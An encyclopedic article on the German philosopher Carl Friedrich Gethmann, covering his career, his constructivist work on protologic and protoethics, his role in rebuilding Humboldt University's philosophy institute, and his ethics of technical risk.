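# Carl Friedrich Gethmann: Career and Main Works

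## Education, posts and academy memberships

Carl Friedrich Gethmann (born 22 January 1944) is a German philosopher who works on logic, the philosophy of language and applied ethics. He belongs to Erlangen constructivism, a school whose members rebuild the language of science and ethics step by step from everyday practice. From 1996 to 2012 he directed the Europäische Akademie, an institute in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler that studies the consequences of science and technology. From 2013 to 2021 he was a member of the Deutscher Ethikrat, the German national ethics council, which advises parliament and government.

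The University of Münster gave Gethmann an honorary doctorate in October 2025. Its faculty praised both his work on logic, language and knowledge and his often politically influential contributions on medicine, the environment and technical risk (University of Münster, 2025).

The dates in the table follow Gethmann's *Lebenslauf* (2025), his own curriculum vitae.

| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
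| 1964–1971 | Studies in Bonn, Innsbruck and Bochum |
| July 1971 | Doctorate, Bochum |
| August 1972 | University lecturer, Essen |
| November 1978 | Habilitation, Konstanz |
| August 1979 | Professor, Essen |
| March 1991 – June 1994 | Chair of the commission for philosophy at Humboldt University, Berlin |
| April 1996 – February 2012 | Director, Europäische Akademie |
| March 2012 – December 2023 | Professor, Siegen |
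| 2013–2021 | Member, Deutscher Ethikrat |
| From 2021 | Guest researcher, Münster |

### Studies and first posts

Gethmann began studying philosophy, education and mathematical logic in Bonn in the summer of 1964. In 1966 he moved to Innsbruck, where the Jesuits Emerich Coreth and Otto Muck read the Thomist tradition through Kant's question of what makes knowledge possible. In August 1967 he received a licentiate there, a degree below the doctorate, though a shorter curriculum vitae, Gethmann (2025), dates it to 1968. From 1968 he studied in Bochum, where his teachers included Hans Blumenberg and the Heidegger scholar Otto Pöggeler. His doctoral thesis of July 1971 was on the problem of method in Martin Heidegger's philosophy.

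Gethmann engaged with logic, and with the school he later joined, from the start. His logic teacher in Innsbruck, Vladimir Richter, had published a book in 1965 on "operative logic", the approach in which the mathematician Paul Lorenzen explained logical rules as rules for operating with signs. Gethmann's publication list, *Veröffentlichungen* (2024), includes a 1967 review of the book. By 1969, when he was 25, he had also published a short article on whether Heidegger's question of being has a place in an operative theory of language, and he continued to combine the two.

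Gethmann began work in October 1968 as an assistant at the teacher training college in Essen. When a university opened in Essen in 1972, he became a lecturer there and, at 28, its vice-rector for teaching, a post he held until 1974. On the side, he gave about 250 adult education lectures over ten years.

Gethmann completed his habilitation at the University of Konstanz on 30 November 1978. In Germany, this post-doctoral qualification traditionally entitles a scholar to teach a subject independently and be appointed professor. His written thesis, *Protologik*, set out a theory of the rules for justifying assertions, which he then used as the foundation for formal logic. His oral presentation was on the concept of "world" in phenomenology, the tradition of Edmund Husserl and Heidegger that describes how things appear in experience. He taught at Konstanz as a *Privatdozent*, a qualified lecturer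 without a chair, until the end of 1980, although he already had his professorship in Essen by August 1979.

### Erlangen constructivism

He went to Konstanz for this rather than Erlangen for reasons related to how the school spread. Lorenzen and the philosopher Wilhelm Kamlah founded it at the University of Erlangen in the 1960s. Their joint textbook, *Logische Propädeutik* (1967), has the subtitle "preschool of reasonable speech". It starts from the complaint that philosophers and scientists talk past one another because they have never agreed on how to use their basic words. Defining each word through other words does not solve this, because the definitions either go on without end, return to a word already used, or stop at a term that everyone simply has to accept. Kamlah and Lorenzen proposed to begin instead with what people can do and show each other in the lifeworld, the everyday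 practice and understanding that people share before any science.

A speaker can teach the word "flute" by pointing to flutes and to things that are not flutes until the learner sorts new cases correctly. A rule may connect the word to others only after that (whatever counts as a flute also counts as an instrument), and explicit definitions come after such rules. Numbers are introduced in a similar way, by writing one stroke and then adding another to any row of strokes. No step may use something that only a later step provides.

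Geometry shows why the order matters. Someone who tests a surface with a ruler already relies on a straight edge, so the idea of flatness cannot be based on the ruler. But a craftsman can make flat surfaces without already having one, by grinding three plates against each other in pairs until each fits both of the others. Three plates are needed because two can fit together when one bulges and the other is hollow, while three fit in every pairing only if all are flat. The constructivists wanted to base physical measurement on procedures of this kind.

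Critics doubted that everyday practice is neutral ground, since it differs between cultures and has already absorbed much science. They also objected that the method does not provide everything working scientists use. Lorenzen's logic does not guarantee that every statement is either true or false, which rules out some standard proofs in mathematics. A geometry that starts from plates ground flat gives Euclidean geometry a priority that many physicists reject because of general relativity. Gethmann addressed the concern about cultural differences in a 1998 essay that defends the lifeworld as the common ground of ethics.

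Jürgen Mittelstraß took his doctorate and habilitation in Erlangen. In 1970 he became professor at Konstanz, then a very young university, where he continued the constructivist programme and combined it with the history of science. He also edited the *Enzyklopädie Philosophie und Wissenschaftstheorie*, a large dictionary of philosophy that began to appear in 1980 and introduced constructivist vocabulary to readers with no connection to Erlangen.

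Gethmann came to the Erlangen school through its books; he never studied or held a chair in Erlangen. In 1969, two years after the textbook appeared, he published an article in the journal *Kant-Studien* on "Logische Propädeutik" as fundamental philosophy, a candidate for the discipline on which all others rest. He lectured on constructive logic and the theory of speech acts in Erlangen in January 1976 and at Konstanz that October, two years before his habilitation. From 1978 he co-edited Mittelstraß's encyclopedia. He wrote well over a hundred entries for its second edition, including the one on constructive philosophy of science.

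Later he became one of the school's historians. In a long 1991 essay, he traced its roots to phenomenology and the philosophy of life, which made his own move from Heidegger to Lorenzen look less like a change of sides. He wrote an English introduction to the school with Geo Siegwart in 1994 and edited a volume in Lorenzen's honour with Mittelstraß in 2010. In the title of a 2008 paper, he played on the old subtitle by asking which secondary school should follow the preschool.

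### Essen, a factory and four refusals

From 1985 to 1992, Gethmann was managing partner of PROGETHA, a firm in Hattingen on the Ruhr that made insulation materials, while keeping his professorship in Essen. His first papers on the ethics of risk date from the same period.

His standing on the academic market changed around 1990. German appointment committees rank their candidates, and in the 1980s they had placed him second in Paderborn and third in Hagen, Bayreuth and Braunschweig. Between 1990 and 1995 he came first on six lists. The change coincides with his move into environmental and technical questions: he had joined a working group on environmental standards at the West Berlin academy in 1987 and another on the "environmental state" in 1988. Five of these lists led to offers, one of them from the new academy for technology assessment in Stuttgart. (Technology assessment is the study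 of the likely consequences of a technology in order to advise those who decide on it.)

Gethmann accepted a full chair in Essen in 1991 and turned down chairs in Stuttgart, Oldenburg, Konstanz (1993) and Bonn (1995). In the longer of his two curricula vitae, he dates the Stuttgart refusal to 1990 and the Oldenburg refusal to 1991. In the shorter one, the years are reversed.

### Rebuilding philosophy at Humboldt University

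After reunification in October 1990, the state of Berlin took charge of Humboldt University, East Germany's leading university. In early December, Barbara Riedmüller-Seel, the Social Democrat who was Berlin's senator (minister) for science, said that renewal was going too slowly because politically compromised staff dominated several departments. The left-wing daily *junge Welt*, which is hostile to the whole process, lists five: law, education, history, philosophy and economics. Thijs (2024) counts six in *Die „Ritter-Kommission“ und ihre Mitglieder*, a study of the commission that rebuilt the history department.

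The government decided to wind up these departments and re-establish them. The legal purpose of winding up (*Abwicklung*) was to end the staff's employment along with the department, without having to prove misconduct by any individual. Students protested, and the rector went to court.

The university had meanwhile set up its own commissions on staff and structure, which Thijs describes as reform-minded. The senator replaced them with structure and appointments commissions under his own direction. Gethmann led the philosophy commission from 23 March 1991 to 30 June 1994. He was also the senator's planning commissioner for the institute, so he acted for the state government rather than the university.

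Gethmann knew East German philosophy better than most West German professors did. In 1984 he published an eighty-page study of the 1950s GDR debate about formal logic and dialectics, in which party philosophers argued over whether formal logic was compatible with Marxism. In the spring of 1985 he lectured in Leipzig to the logicians and to the section for Marxist-Leninist philosophy. In 1990 and 1991 he served as an expert on two evaluation commissions of the Wissenschaftsrat, the council that advises German governments on science policy.

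In *Das Institut für Philosophie*, Horstmann (2010) finds nobody with a notable professional profile at the institute in the Weimar Republic, under the Nazis or in the GDR, apart from Nicolai Hartmann, who represented the subject from the early 1930s to the end of the Second World War. From the GDR years he thinks only Kurt Hager needs a mention, and only for his ideological role, since Hager wanted to restrict philosophy to Marxism-Leninism. This sweeping verdict deserves some caution because Horstmann held a chair at the refounded institute from 1995 and was judging his own colleagues' predecessors.

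The new institute looked much like a large West German one. By 2010 its professorships covered ten fields, including ancient philosophy, German idealism, ethics, the philosophy of mind, and logic and the philosophy of language. Some came after Gethmann's time, since Horstmann reports that the institute grew steadily for twenty years.

Philosophers from East and West went on arguing, partly over Karl Marx's eleventh thesis on Feuerbach, which is displayed in the foyer of the university's main building. In it, Marx wrote that philosophers have only interpreted the world, while the point is to change it. In a lecture series in the winter of 1994/95, they debated whether the thesis should remain the motto of a renewed university. Pasternack, in the annotated bibliography *Philosophie & Philosophen in der DDR. Philosophie in Ostdeutschland nach 1989*, credits the series with bringing an overheated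 quarrel down to a level that suited its subject. One of the speakers was Oswald Schwemmer, who had written a constructivist textbook with Lorenzen.

Whether the rebuilding as a whole succeeded depends on how success is measured. Jarausch (2016), in *Die Umgestaltung der Humboldt Universität, 1989/90*, contrasts an account of successful renewal with one of an ideological purge and asks whether academic quality or continuity of staff should count for more. According to junge Welt, over 3,000 people across the university lost their posts in the early 1990s, though philosophy may have fared better or worse than the university overall. Pasternack (1999), in *Ein Bildungswissenschaftler zum Reformprozess an ostdeutschen Universitäten*, observed that a conflict over aims had given way to a conflict over interpretation. Humboldt University gave Gethmann an honorary doctorate in December 2003.

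### Later posts

From July 1993, Gethmann headed the department for technology assessment at the Institut für Wissenschaft und Ethik in Bonn. He left in April 1996, when he became director of the Europäische Akademie, where he stayed until the end of February 2012. He then became professor of the ethics of science at the University of Siegen, where he also taught medical ethics in the life sciences faculty from January 2021 to December 2023. Gethmann gives two starting dates for his position as guest researcher in legal philosophy at Münster, October 2021 and January 2024. The later date immediately follows the end of his time in Siegen.

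### Academies, offices and honours

Gethmann is an elected member of four learned academies. One is Academia Europaea, a London-based academy of scholars from all disciplines across Europe. Its member page, *Carl Gethmann*, lists his election year as 1989, while he gives 1991.

In April 1998 Gethmann joined the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences, which continues the old Prussian academy. The academy looks after long-running scholarly editions and sets up working groups on public questions. He was spokesman of a group on standards in health care from 1999 to 2003 and sat on the commission for the edition of Kant's writings from 2003 to 2008.

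The Leopoldina in Halle elected Gethmann as a member in December 2002. It has been Germany's national academy of sciences since 2008 and advises politicians on scientific matters. In October 2008 he joined acatech, the national academy of engineering, which advises politicians on technology. From December 2015 to February 2019 he was on the board of directors of "Energy Systems of the Future", a joint project of the German academies.

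Gethmann was president of the Deutsche Gesellschaft für Philosophie, the German Philosophical Society, from 2006 to 2008. The president's university hosts the society's congress, and the September 2008 congress took place in Essen under the title "Lifeworld and Science", a constructivist theme that Gethmann had used for a book in 1991. Gethmann published the congress papers as *Lebenswelt und Wissenschaft* (2011). The society made him an honorary member in 2014. He also received the Federal Cross of Merit in 2006 and an honorary professorship in Cologne, which he dates to 2009 in one curriculum vitae and 2010 in the other.

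Gethmann has kept working well past the usual retirement age. In November 2023 he gave the Münster Lectures in Philosophy. That month he also rejoined the bioethics commission of Rhineland-Palatinate, on which he had served from 2000 to 2013. A volume edited by Kähmen and Koj contains a lecture he gave on the mind-body problem, essays on his work, and his replies. One of the essays defends his view that the rules of logic are social. When Münster awarded him the honorary doctorate on 24 October 2025, he thanked the faculty with a lecture on two concepts of "possibility".

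## Justifying logic and ethics through rules of argument

### Heidegger on acting and knowing

Gethmann's first book, *Verstehen und Auslegung* ("Understanding and Interpretation", 1974), like his doctoral thesis, is about the problem of method in Heidegger. It shares its title with section 32 of Heidegger's main work, *Being and Time* (1927). For Heidegger, understanding is first of all an ability. A carpenter understands a hammer by hammering with it. Interpretation makes explicit what the carpenter already grasped in using it, for example that the hammer is too heavy for the job. Assertion comes later still, picking out one property and ascribing it to a thing.

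In 1993 Gethmann collected his essays on Heidegger as *Dasein: Erkennen und Handeln*. "Dasein" is Heidegger's word for the way human beings exist, and the subtitle means "knowing and acting". One essay is about Heidegger's account of how science develops out of everyday dealings with things. A carpenter who says "the hammer is heavy" is complaining and perhaps asking for a lighter one. A physicist who says the same thing is talking about a body with mass, and the job no longer matters. Heidegger explains the physicist's attitude as a modification of the carpenter's.

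Another essay discusses what Kant called a scandal of philosophy, that nobody had proved that an external world exists. Heidegger answered that the scandal is that philosophers keep looking for a proof, since a person who doubts the world is already involved in it. If he is right, philosophy can start from what people do, rather than from a consciousness that must then find a way out to things. Gethmann used the phrase "from consciousness to action" as the title of a 1987 essay and a 2007 book.

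On this reading, Heidegger and the Erlangen constructivists both begin in the lifeworld and treat science as something people build on skills they already have. Anxiety, death and authenticity, for which many readers know *Being and Time*, matter much less. But Heidegger offers little guidance on what to do when a listener rejects an assertion. The philosopher Ernst Tugendhat objected in 1967 that Heidegger equates truth with uncovering things, and so loses the distinction between uncovering them as they are and getting them wrong. Gethmann wrote on Heidegger's concept of truth in 1974 and 1989. He turned to dialogue for rules on how to settle disputed assertions.

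### Protologic

Anyone who tries to justify logic seems to need logic to do it. Karl-Otto Apel wanted to stop this regress with an ultimate justification, arguing that a sceptic who argues against the rules of argument already relies on them. Critical rationalists replaced justification with the testing of hypotheses. Sander (2002) explains in *Redesequenzen* that the constructivists instead go back to what people have mastered before they do any science. Sander is well informed but close to Gethmann, who was an examiner of his study and had already written essays with him.

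Gethmann chose the practice of justificatory discourse. A proponent asserts something. An opponent either agrees, which ends the discourse, or doubts it, which obliges the proponent to support her assertion with another one. He can then agree to the new assertion or doubt that too. (German has separate words for justifying assertions, *Begründung*, and justifying demands, *Rechtfertigung*. The English term covers both.)

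The argument from this practice to logic has six steps:

1. People assert, doubt and agree before they learn any logic.
2. Each of these acts affects what the other person may or must do next. A question calls for an answer, and a doubted assertion calls for support.
3. Speakers follow such rules without being able to state them, but they can tell whether a proposed wording is right.
4. Some of the rules hold whatever the topic is and whoever is speaking.
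5. The meaning of words such as "and" and "if" lies in the rules for using them in these exchanges.
6. A logical rule therefore has a justification if it spells out what speakers who follow the rules of discourse already accept.

The fourth step matters most because everyday arguments differ greatly between settings. In *Protologik*, Gethmann (1979) maintains that a philosopher can start from everyday argument and still formulate rules that hold beyond a single situation. The fifth step avoids circular explanations of the logical words. For example, explaining that "A and B" is true when A is true and B is true already uses "and". In *Pragmatische Regeln des logischen Argumentierens*, Hinst (1982) argues that to introduce the logical words without circularity, one has to consider the speech acts in which people use them.

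Lorenzen had already tried twice to find the basis of logic in practice. In his operative logic, he began with the ability to manipulate signs. One of his calculi allows a person to write "+", to add "0" to any figure already on the page, and to put a "+" on each side of such a figure. Anyone can show that "+0" is derivable by writing it down, which requires no logic. A rule counts as logical if adding it to any calculus yields no figures that the calculus could not already produce. Gethmann objected that this basis is very narrow. As Sander puts it, people transform strings of signs at most on the border between science and the lifeworld, and it is doubtful whether bricklaying is the same kind of activity.

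Lorenzen's second attempt, dialogical logic, is closer to protologic. Two people play a game over a statement, and the rules for attacking and defending it give the logical words their meaning.

| Statement | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| not A | assert A | none |
| A and B | choose one of the two | defend the one chosen |
| A or B | challenge the whole | choose one and defend it |
| if A, then B | assert A | assert B |

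The opponent attacks the statement "if it has rained, then it has rained" by asserting that it has rained, and the proponent defends it by asserting the same. When he challenges her to support this, she challenges him to support his own assertion first. She wins if he cannot, and if he can, she wins by using the same support for hers. She wins whether or not it has rained, so the statement is logically true.

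Gethmann doubted that these rules were as natural as Lorenzen thought. People usually doubt "if it has rained, the street is wet" by doubting the connection between rain and wet streets, which they can do without asserting that it has rained. The attack in the table also combines two speech acts that Lorenzen does not separate, doubting the conditional and asserting its first half.

Sander adds that the choice of rules determines which logic results. Suppose the proponent asserts "A or not A". The opponent challenges her, she chooses "not A", and he attacks by asserting A. Since he has now asserted A himself, she would like to go back and choose A instead. If the rules let her answer any earlier attack, she wins, and the result is classical logic. If she may answer only the latest attack, she cannot rely on winning, and the result is Lorenzen's constructive logic. Neither rule is more natural,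 so the game cannot show that one logic is better.

In *Protologik*, Gethmann gave rules for introducing and removing each logical word, stated as speech acts in a dialogue. These rules change the exchange about the street. The proponent asserts that if it has rained, the street is wet. The opponent doubts this without committing himself to any claim about the weather. She asks him to suppose that it has rained. He agrees that the street has no roof, that the rain would then have fallen on it, and that water makes asphalt wet. She has now reached "the street is wet" on the supposition that it has rained, which entitles her to assert the conditional. If he later grants that it has rained, she can conclude that the street is wet without repeating the intermediate steps.

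### Objections and the reply of 1983

In 1982 Gethmann edited *Logik und Pragmatik*, a volume on whether and how the rules of logical language can be justified. Five of its essays appear in his publication list under criticism of *Protologik*. In one of these, *Logische Kommunikation und Kommunikative Logik*, Grewendorf (1982) examined the project of finding rules of discourse that apply regardless of the situation. In a second essay he discussed the two basic acts, asserting and agreeing.

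Kuno Lorenz, who had developed the dialogue games with Lorenzen, called it misleading to equate justifications with argumentations. An opponent may agree because he is tired, impressed or badly informed, and such agreement justifies nothing. Conversely, a craftsman who has ground three plates until each fits the others has good reason to call them flat, even if nobody asks him to argue for it. Protologic can require that agreement follow the rules, but it must then explain why agreement under these particular rules is worth more than any other.

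Hans Julius Schneider questioned whether "if, then" serves to shorten discourse. In the example of the wet street it does, because the conditional records steps that the two speakers would otherwise have to repeat. But people also assert conditionals when they have no discourse to shorten, for instance about what would have happened if a war had ended differently.

Gethmann returned to the conditional in a four-page article of 1983, *Zur Pragmatik des konstruktiven Subjunktors* ("Subjunktor" is the constructivists' name for "if, then"). As the title indicates, he still treated it as a matter of pragmatics, of what speakers do with it. The introduction rule gives him a partial reply to Schneider, since a proponent can ask her opponent to suppose something neither of them believes. The conditional then settles in advance a piece of discourse that may never take place. It is doubtful whether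 "shortening" is still the right word for this. In 1985 he treated negation similarly, in nearly thirty pages.

Other constructivists gave the conditional a different purpose. In *Bemerkungen zu Standardlogiken und zur ‘Kulturalistischen Logikbegründung’ Dirk Hartmanns*, Zahn (2001) starts from the wish to say that a rule of inference is applicable, or that it transfers the right to assert from premises to conclusion. This purpose leads at least to minimal logic, which is weaker than Lorenzen's system, and people can then relax the rules to get more convenient ones. Gethmann had found "stumbling blocks" in an earlier version of Zahn's approach.

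A more basic doubt is whether logic needs to be justified through dialogue at all. Sander points out that drawing conclusions is as much a part of everyday life as disputing. A philosopher could therefore compare the rules of inference directly with the inferences people accept, and adjust each to the other until they match. Sander directs this objection at Lorenzen, but it also applies to Gethmann unless the rules of discourse are less open to dispute than the rules of logic they are supposed to support. That may be true of the rules for asserting and doubting, but judging by the 1982 volume, it is not true of the rules for "if".

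### Protoethics

For Gethmann, ethics concerns demands rather than assertions. In 1979, the same year as *Protologik*, he published *Zur formalen Pragmatik der Normenbegründung*, on the speech act of justifying and its rules. The main statement of his ethics, "Proto-Ethik", followed in 1982. An English version, "Protoethics", appeared in a volume dated 1989 in his own list and 1985 in Philosophie.ch's *Carl Friedrich Gethmann*.

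Sander explains the theory with a corkscrew. One person asks another to fetch it, and the other asks why. The first can answer that the purpose is to open the bottle. This answer justifies the request if both of them want the bottle open and a corkscrew will open it. If the bottle has a crown cap, they disagree about a fact, which they have to settle as they would any other assertion. If the second person is not thirsty, he does not share the purpose, so it fails as a reason.

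The speaker can then appeal to a rule that the other person accepts, such as an agreement to take turns fetching things. If he accepts no such rule, she can appeal to one that applies to everyone, or to everyone in a certain position, such as "Everybody has to help." Gethmann calls these moves finalisation, generalisation and universalisation. Universalisation gives the strongest support, but it raises the question of how to justify a rule for everyone.

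Gethmann treats a moral norm as a demand on everybody. Its justification therefore cannot depend on what a particular listener wants, since others may not want the same thing. The justification also cannot depend on who makes the demand and who has to comply. A landlord who defends a rule about evictions must be able to defend it in the tenant's place too. In his later ethics, Gethmann calls this "party invariance".

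In 1978 Gethmann published an essay on justifying norms and putting them into force. These are different, since a parliament can enact a rule that nobody could defend to everyone affected, and a defensible rule may never become law. The history of a norm also does not settle whether it is valid.

Moral realism has little role in this approach. Realists hold that "cruelty is wrong" is true because of a moral fact, which would exist even if nobody recognised it. For Gethmann, the sentence is used to forbid cruelty. A listener can ask why, and the speaker can answer by naming purposes and rules. Adding that the prohibition corresponds to a moral fact gives the listener nothing further to examine.

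He rejects an ethics of values for similar reasons. Max Scheler and Nicolai Hartmann believed that people grasp values such as nobility or justice through feeling, and that these values form a hierarchy. But when two people feel different rankings, neither can show the other to be wrong. In his general ethics, *Konstruktive Ethik* (2023), Gethmann sets out to reconstruct obligations of different strength without strong assumptions of either kind.

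Realists have two good replies. One is that a whole society can agree on something terrible, as slave-owning societies did. Gethmann can answer that the slaves had no say and that no owner could have defended slavery if he had been a slave himself, but this answer depends on who has the right to take part in the argument. The other reply comes from the logician Peter Geach. Someone who says "if lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong" does not forbid lying, yet "lying is wrong" means the same in that sentence as it does on its own. A theory that takes moral sentences to be demands has to explain this. Protologic may help because it explains "if" through the moves that speakers may make. In this example, whoever accepts the first prohibition has to accept the second. But this requires rules of inference for demands as well as for assertions, and *Konstruktive Ethik* accordingly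 has a section on practical inference.

### *Konstruktive Ethik* and the filter model

Gethmann regards duty ethics, utility ethics and virtue ethics as complementary, although philosophers usually present them as rivals. Duty ethics, in Kant's tradition, concerns what people owe one another. Utility ethics, above all utilitarianism, concerns which action has the best consequences, and virtue ethics, which goes back to the Greeks, concerns what a good person would do. Gethmann applies them one after another, like filters. He starts with obligations and entitlements that allow no weighing, then weighs chances against risks, and finally asks what is appropriate in the situation. These steps correspond roughly to duty, utility and virtue.

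Suppose a woman needs a kidney and her brother is a suitable donor. The first filter removes every option that takes his kidney without his free consent or relies on threats or deception, however much she would gain. For the remaining options, the doctors compare her prospects with a transplant to those on dialysis, and weigh the difference against the risks of the operation for him. If his own kidneys are weak, donation may be ruled out at this stage. The last filter concerns the siblings' particular circumstances. He may be raising small children alone, or the family may be putting so much pressure on him that a tactful doctor would speak to him in private and give him an easy way to refuse.

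The order matters because, if the doctors weighed benefits first, a large enough gain for the sister could outweigh her brother's refusal. The order also means that the model is not neutral between the theories it combines. A utilitarian does not accept that anything is exempt from weighing, and will see the model as duty ethics with some utilitarian calculation added later. The filters may also let through several options or none, and the model then needs a further rule for choosing.

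Since 2023, critics have challenged protoethics over animals, which cannot make demands or answer them. Gethmann's book covers animals, infants and future generations through "indirect discourses", in which others argue on their behalf. Two contributors to the volume edited by Kähmen and Koj examine what protoethics implies for animal rights and discuss Gethmann's disagreement with Peter Singer, who bases moral concern on the capacity to suffer. In his reply, Gethmann questions whether that capacity is a coherent basis for demands about animal welfare. His own approach also has a difficulty, because someone has to decide which animals need a representative, and the animals cannot object if they are given none.

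The same problem underlies the oldest objection to theories of this type. Agreement under rules is supposed to justify norms, but the rules already contain norms. They require people to answer doubts with reasons instead of threats, and to give everyone affected a hearing. *Konstruktive Ethik* itself places the right to take part, and the virtues of participants, among the foundations of just social relations. *Norms in Deliberation* raises a similar objection to Jürgen Habermas, who holds that valid norms are those that everyone affected could agree to in rational discourse. His defense of this principle assumes that mutual recognition between equals is built into human communication, which the study of argument alone does not establish.

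Apel would reply that nobody can reject the norms of argument without using them, but Gethmann claims less. In 1977 he and Rainer Hegselmann placed the problem of justification between "decisionism", which rests basic norms on a bare choice, and "fundamentalism", which looks for an unshakeable first principle. He concedes that justification has presuppositions and locates them in practices people already take part in. Schwemmer also wanted to tie ethics back to its place in life, and in *Praxis Methode und Vernunft* (1978) he expected critics to call this nostalgic or naive. Such critics have a point, since everyday practice includes giving orders and excluding people as well as giving reasons. Gethmann has to select the part he regards as reasonable, and justifying that selection by the rules of discourse would be circular.

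## Which technical risks may be imposed on people

### The Europäische Akademie and its project groups

From the late 1980s Gethmann applied his theory of how norms are justified to technical risk. A power station or a waste repository exposes people to dangers they did not choose, so whoever builds one owes them a justification. At the Europäische Akademie he could look for such justifications with scientists, lawyers and economists.

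The state of Rhineland-Palatinate and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) founded the Akademie in 1996 as a non-profit company and provided its basic funding. Gethmann had already written an assessment of manned space missions with Peter Janich and H. Sax in 1993, which the DLR published under its earlier name.

Decker (2007), who ran three of the institute's projects, describes in *Angewandte interdisziplinäre Forschung in der Technikfolgenabschätzung* how it worked. A preliminary project turned a public problem into questions for particular disciplines. For a project on robots, Gethmann suggested asking whether they can replace human beings. An engineer will take this to mean whether the robot can do the job. An economist asks how large a building must be before a window-cleaning robot costs less than a window cleaner. A lawyer asks who is liable if a robot that has kept learning since it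 left the factory knocks someone over, and an ethicist asks whether people should hand over nursing or raising children to robots at all.

Decker thinks about ten people can hold a discussion of this kind, so the institute ranked the disciplines by relevance. The robotics group had an AI researcher as a full member. An expert on comparative law wrote a supplementary study, and the group discussed the connection of prostheses to human nerves only at individual meetings. The institute preferred established scholars because they can present rival schools in their field fairly, while younger ones have to make their names by defending a position. Decker adds that well-known names give a study more legitimacy with its readers. This fits badly with Gethmann's theory, in which an argument counts the same whoever puts it forward.

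The group first agreed on what its terms meant. Engineers call a robot "autonomous", but philosophers and lawyers use the word for persons, and an automatic garage door has a sensor, a control unit and a motor, as a robot does. The members then rewrote their drafts in response to one another's questions. The lawyer needed to know whether a robot was more like a thing, an animal or an assistant, so the engineers had to describe their machines in ways that were relevant to that question. The group then arranged its arguments into chains, each leading to a recommendation for politicians, scientists or the public, and published them as one joint text.

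The resulting book, *Robotik* (2001) by Thomas Christaller and others, recommends that humans stay at the top of the decision hierarchy so that they remain responsible for what robots do. Gethmann edited the series in which the book appeared but did not co-write it.

According to Gethmann, the institute took the name IQIB (Institut für qualifizierende Innovationsforschung und -beratung, an institute for innovation research and consulting) in March 2019. It kept its working method. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Forschung* (Gethmann, Buxmann and colleagues, 2022) presents a study that used this method and that the DLR helped to finance.

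### Rational technology assessment

In September 1996 Gethmann and the physicist and philosopher Armin Grunwald published a survey of existing approaches to technology assessment as the first booklet in the institute's "grey series". Gethmann set out his own programme in a 1998 essay, "Rationale Technikfolgenbeurteilung". The usual German word for technology assessment, *Technikfolgenabschätzung*, suggests estimating consequences, while *Beurteilung* means judging them. Rational technology assessment involves both describing a technology's consequences and judging them by norms that people can justify in argument.

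*Back to the Roots* (Grunwald, Krings and colleagues, 2025) reprints an English version of Gethmann's "Rational technology assessment", along with an essay in which Grunwald explains why description is not enough. Anyone who wants to steer a technology needs to know the present situation, which means lead to which ends, and which goals to pursue. If a city is considering a waste incinerator, researchers can measure the present pollution, calculate what better filters would cost and count the residents who object, but these results don't determine whether the council should build it.

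Purely descriptive studies tend to rely on opinion polls to determine which risks may be imposed on people. Gethmann and Grunwald regard this as an illegitimate step from what is the case to what ought to be. They distinguish between whether people in fact put up with a risk (acceptance) and whether they can reasonably be asked to (acceptability). For example, people may accept a dangerous factory because they need the work, or reject a harmless mast because it is ugly.

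The sociologist Niklas Luhmann doubted that ethics could help here. He argued that modern societies have no shared morality and that moral language hardens conflicts. Grunwald concedes that some German disputes over technology make the point about moral language plausible. He answers the point about shared morality by arguing that people need ethics because their moralities conflict. A society with one binding morality, he says, would have no such conflicts to resolve. This is a good reply, but it depends on the parties wanting to settle their conflict by argument.

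### The consistency principle

In *Rationale Risikobeurteilung*, Gethmann gives a short version of his argument on risk. He holds that two features of modern technology make a special ethics necessary. One is uncertainty, since people who use complex technology cannot be sure of achieving their purpose or avoiding side effects. The other is inequality, since the people who bear the damage are often not the ones who benefit. His example is the industrialist who fills the air of the Ruhr with soot and enjoys the profits on the Riviera.

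The argument then proceeds in four steps:

1. "Risky" describes actions, and the degree of risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, both expressed in numbers.
2. What people actually accept does not show what is acceptable, because many of them misjudge risks badly and their choices are inconsistent.
3. Nobody can prove that a person must accept a particular risk, such as flying. But someone who drives should be all the more willing to fly if flying is less risky and the benefit is the same.
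4. In general, anyone who is ready to take a risk, or to impose it on others, must also be ready to take one that is no greater, other things being equal as regards the benefit.

Gethmann calls the fourth step the principle of pragmatic consistency. As worded, it concerns what a person should be willing to do, and he then draws a conclusion about what others may ask of her. If she has accepted a degree of risk by choosing a way of life, they may expect her to accept the same degree of risk from an action under debate, provided that its benefit is at least as great.

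The first step leaves out fear, which some psychologists and sociologists want to add as a third factor. Gethmann thinks it is very difficult to express fear in a way that holds for everyone. Wagner (2003), in *Prolegomena zu einer Ethik des Risikos*, explains why using Gethmann's comparison with insurance. Members of the same risk group pay the same premium, although each member's danger of falling ill changes all the time. For Gethmann, risk belongs to a type of situation and does not depend on how threatened somebody feels.

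The principle also avoids the illegitimate inference that a risk is acceptable because people accept it. Gethmann treats people's driving as a commitment and asks them to be consistent, without claiming that driving is right because people do it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that driving to work gives a woman a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying each year. The government plans a radioactive waste repository near her home, which would give each resident a 1 in 10 million chance of dying each year. The harm is one death in both cases, so driving is 500 times as risky. If she says the repository is too dangerous, Gethmann can point out that she already takes a far greater risk by driving to work.

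But driving gets her to work, while the repository benefits her no more than it benefits a family 300 kilometres away who used the same electricity. The condition of equal benefit therefore fails unless the town gets something in return, such as jobs or lower taxes. (Wagner complains that the principle ignores benefits. This is a fair criticism of the 1993 version as he reports it, but the wording above includes them.) Her neighbour, who has no car and takes few risks, has made no commitment that the government could appeal to. Since the government cannot build a repository for drivers only, it needs a further argument for him.

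The multiplication also treats very different harms as equal. One certain death a year and a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that a thousand people die both come to one expected death a year, but the second could destroy a town. Gethmann accepts that people should compare risks within classes, but warns against taking this too far, because anyone who thinks pain and money are incomparable would have to abolish damages for pain. Wagner grants that comparison is possible in principle, but would have liked an example in which Gethmann carries one out in money. Wagner would rather compare similar risks, such as those of two kinds of power station, than the risks of skiing and living next to a nuclear plant.

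### Involuntary, unequal and unknown risks

In 1987 Gethmann argued that whoever accepts road traffic in West Germany, with about 9,000 deaths a year, must also accept this level of risk from other technical installations. But it is doubtful who has accepted traffic in this sense, since a pedestrian has to cross the road whether or not she approves of cars. In his 1993 essay on acting under risk, Gethmann himself distinguished between taking a risk and living under one, and allowed only chosen risks to be compared. By that standard, his 1987 argument applies at most to drivers, who also impose a risk on others, and not to everyone who lives in a country with roads.

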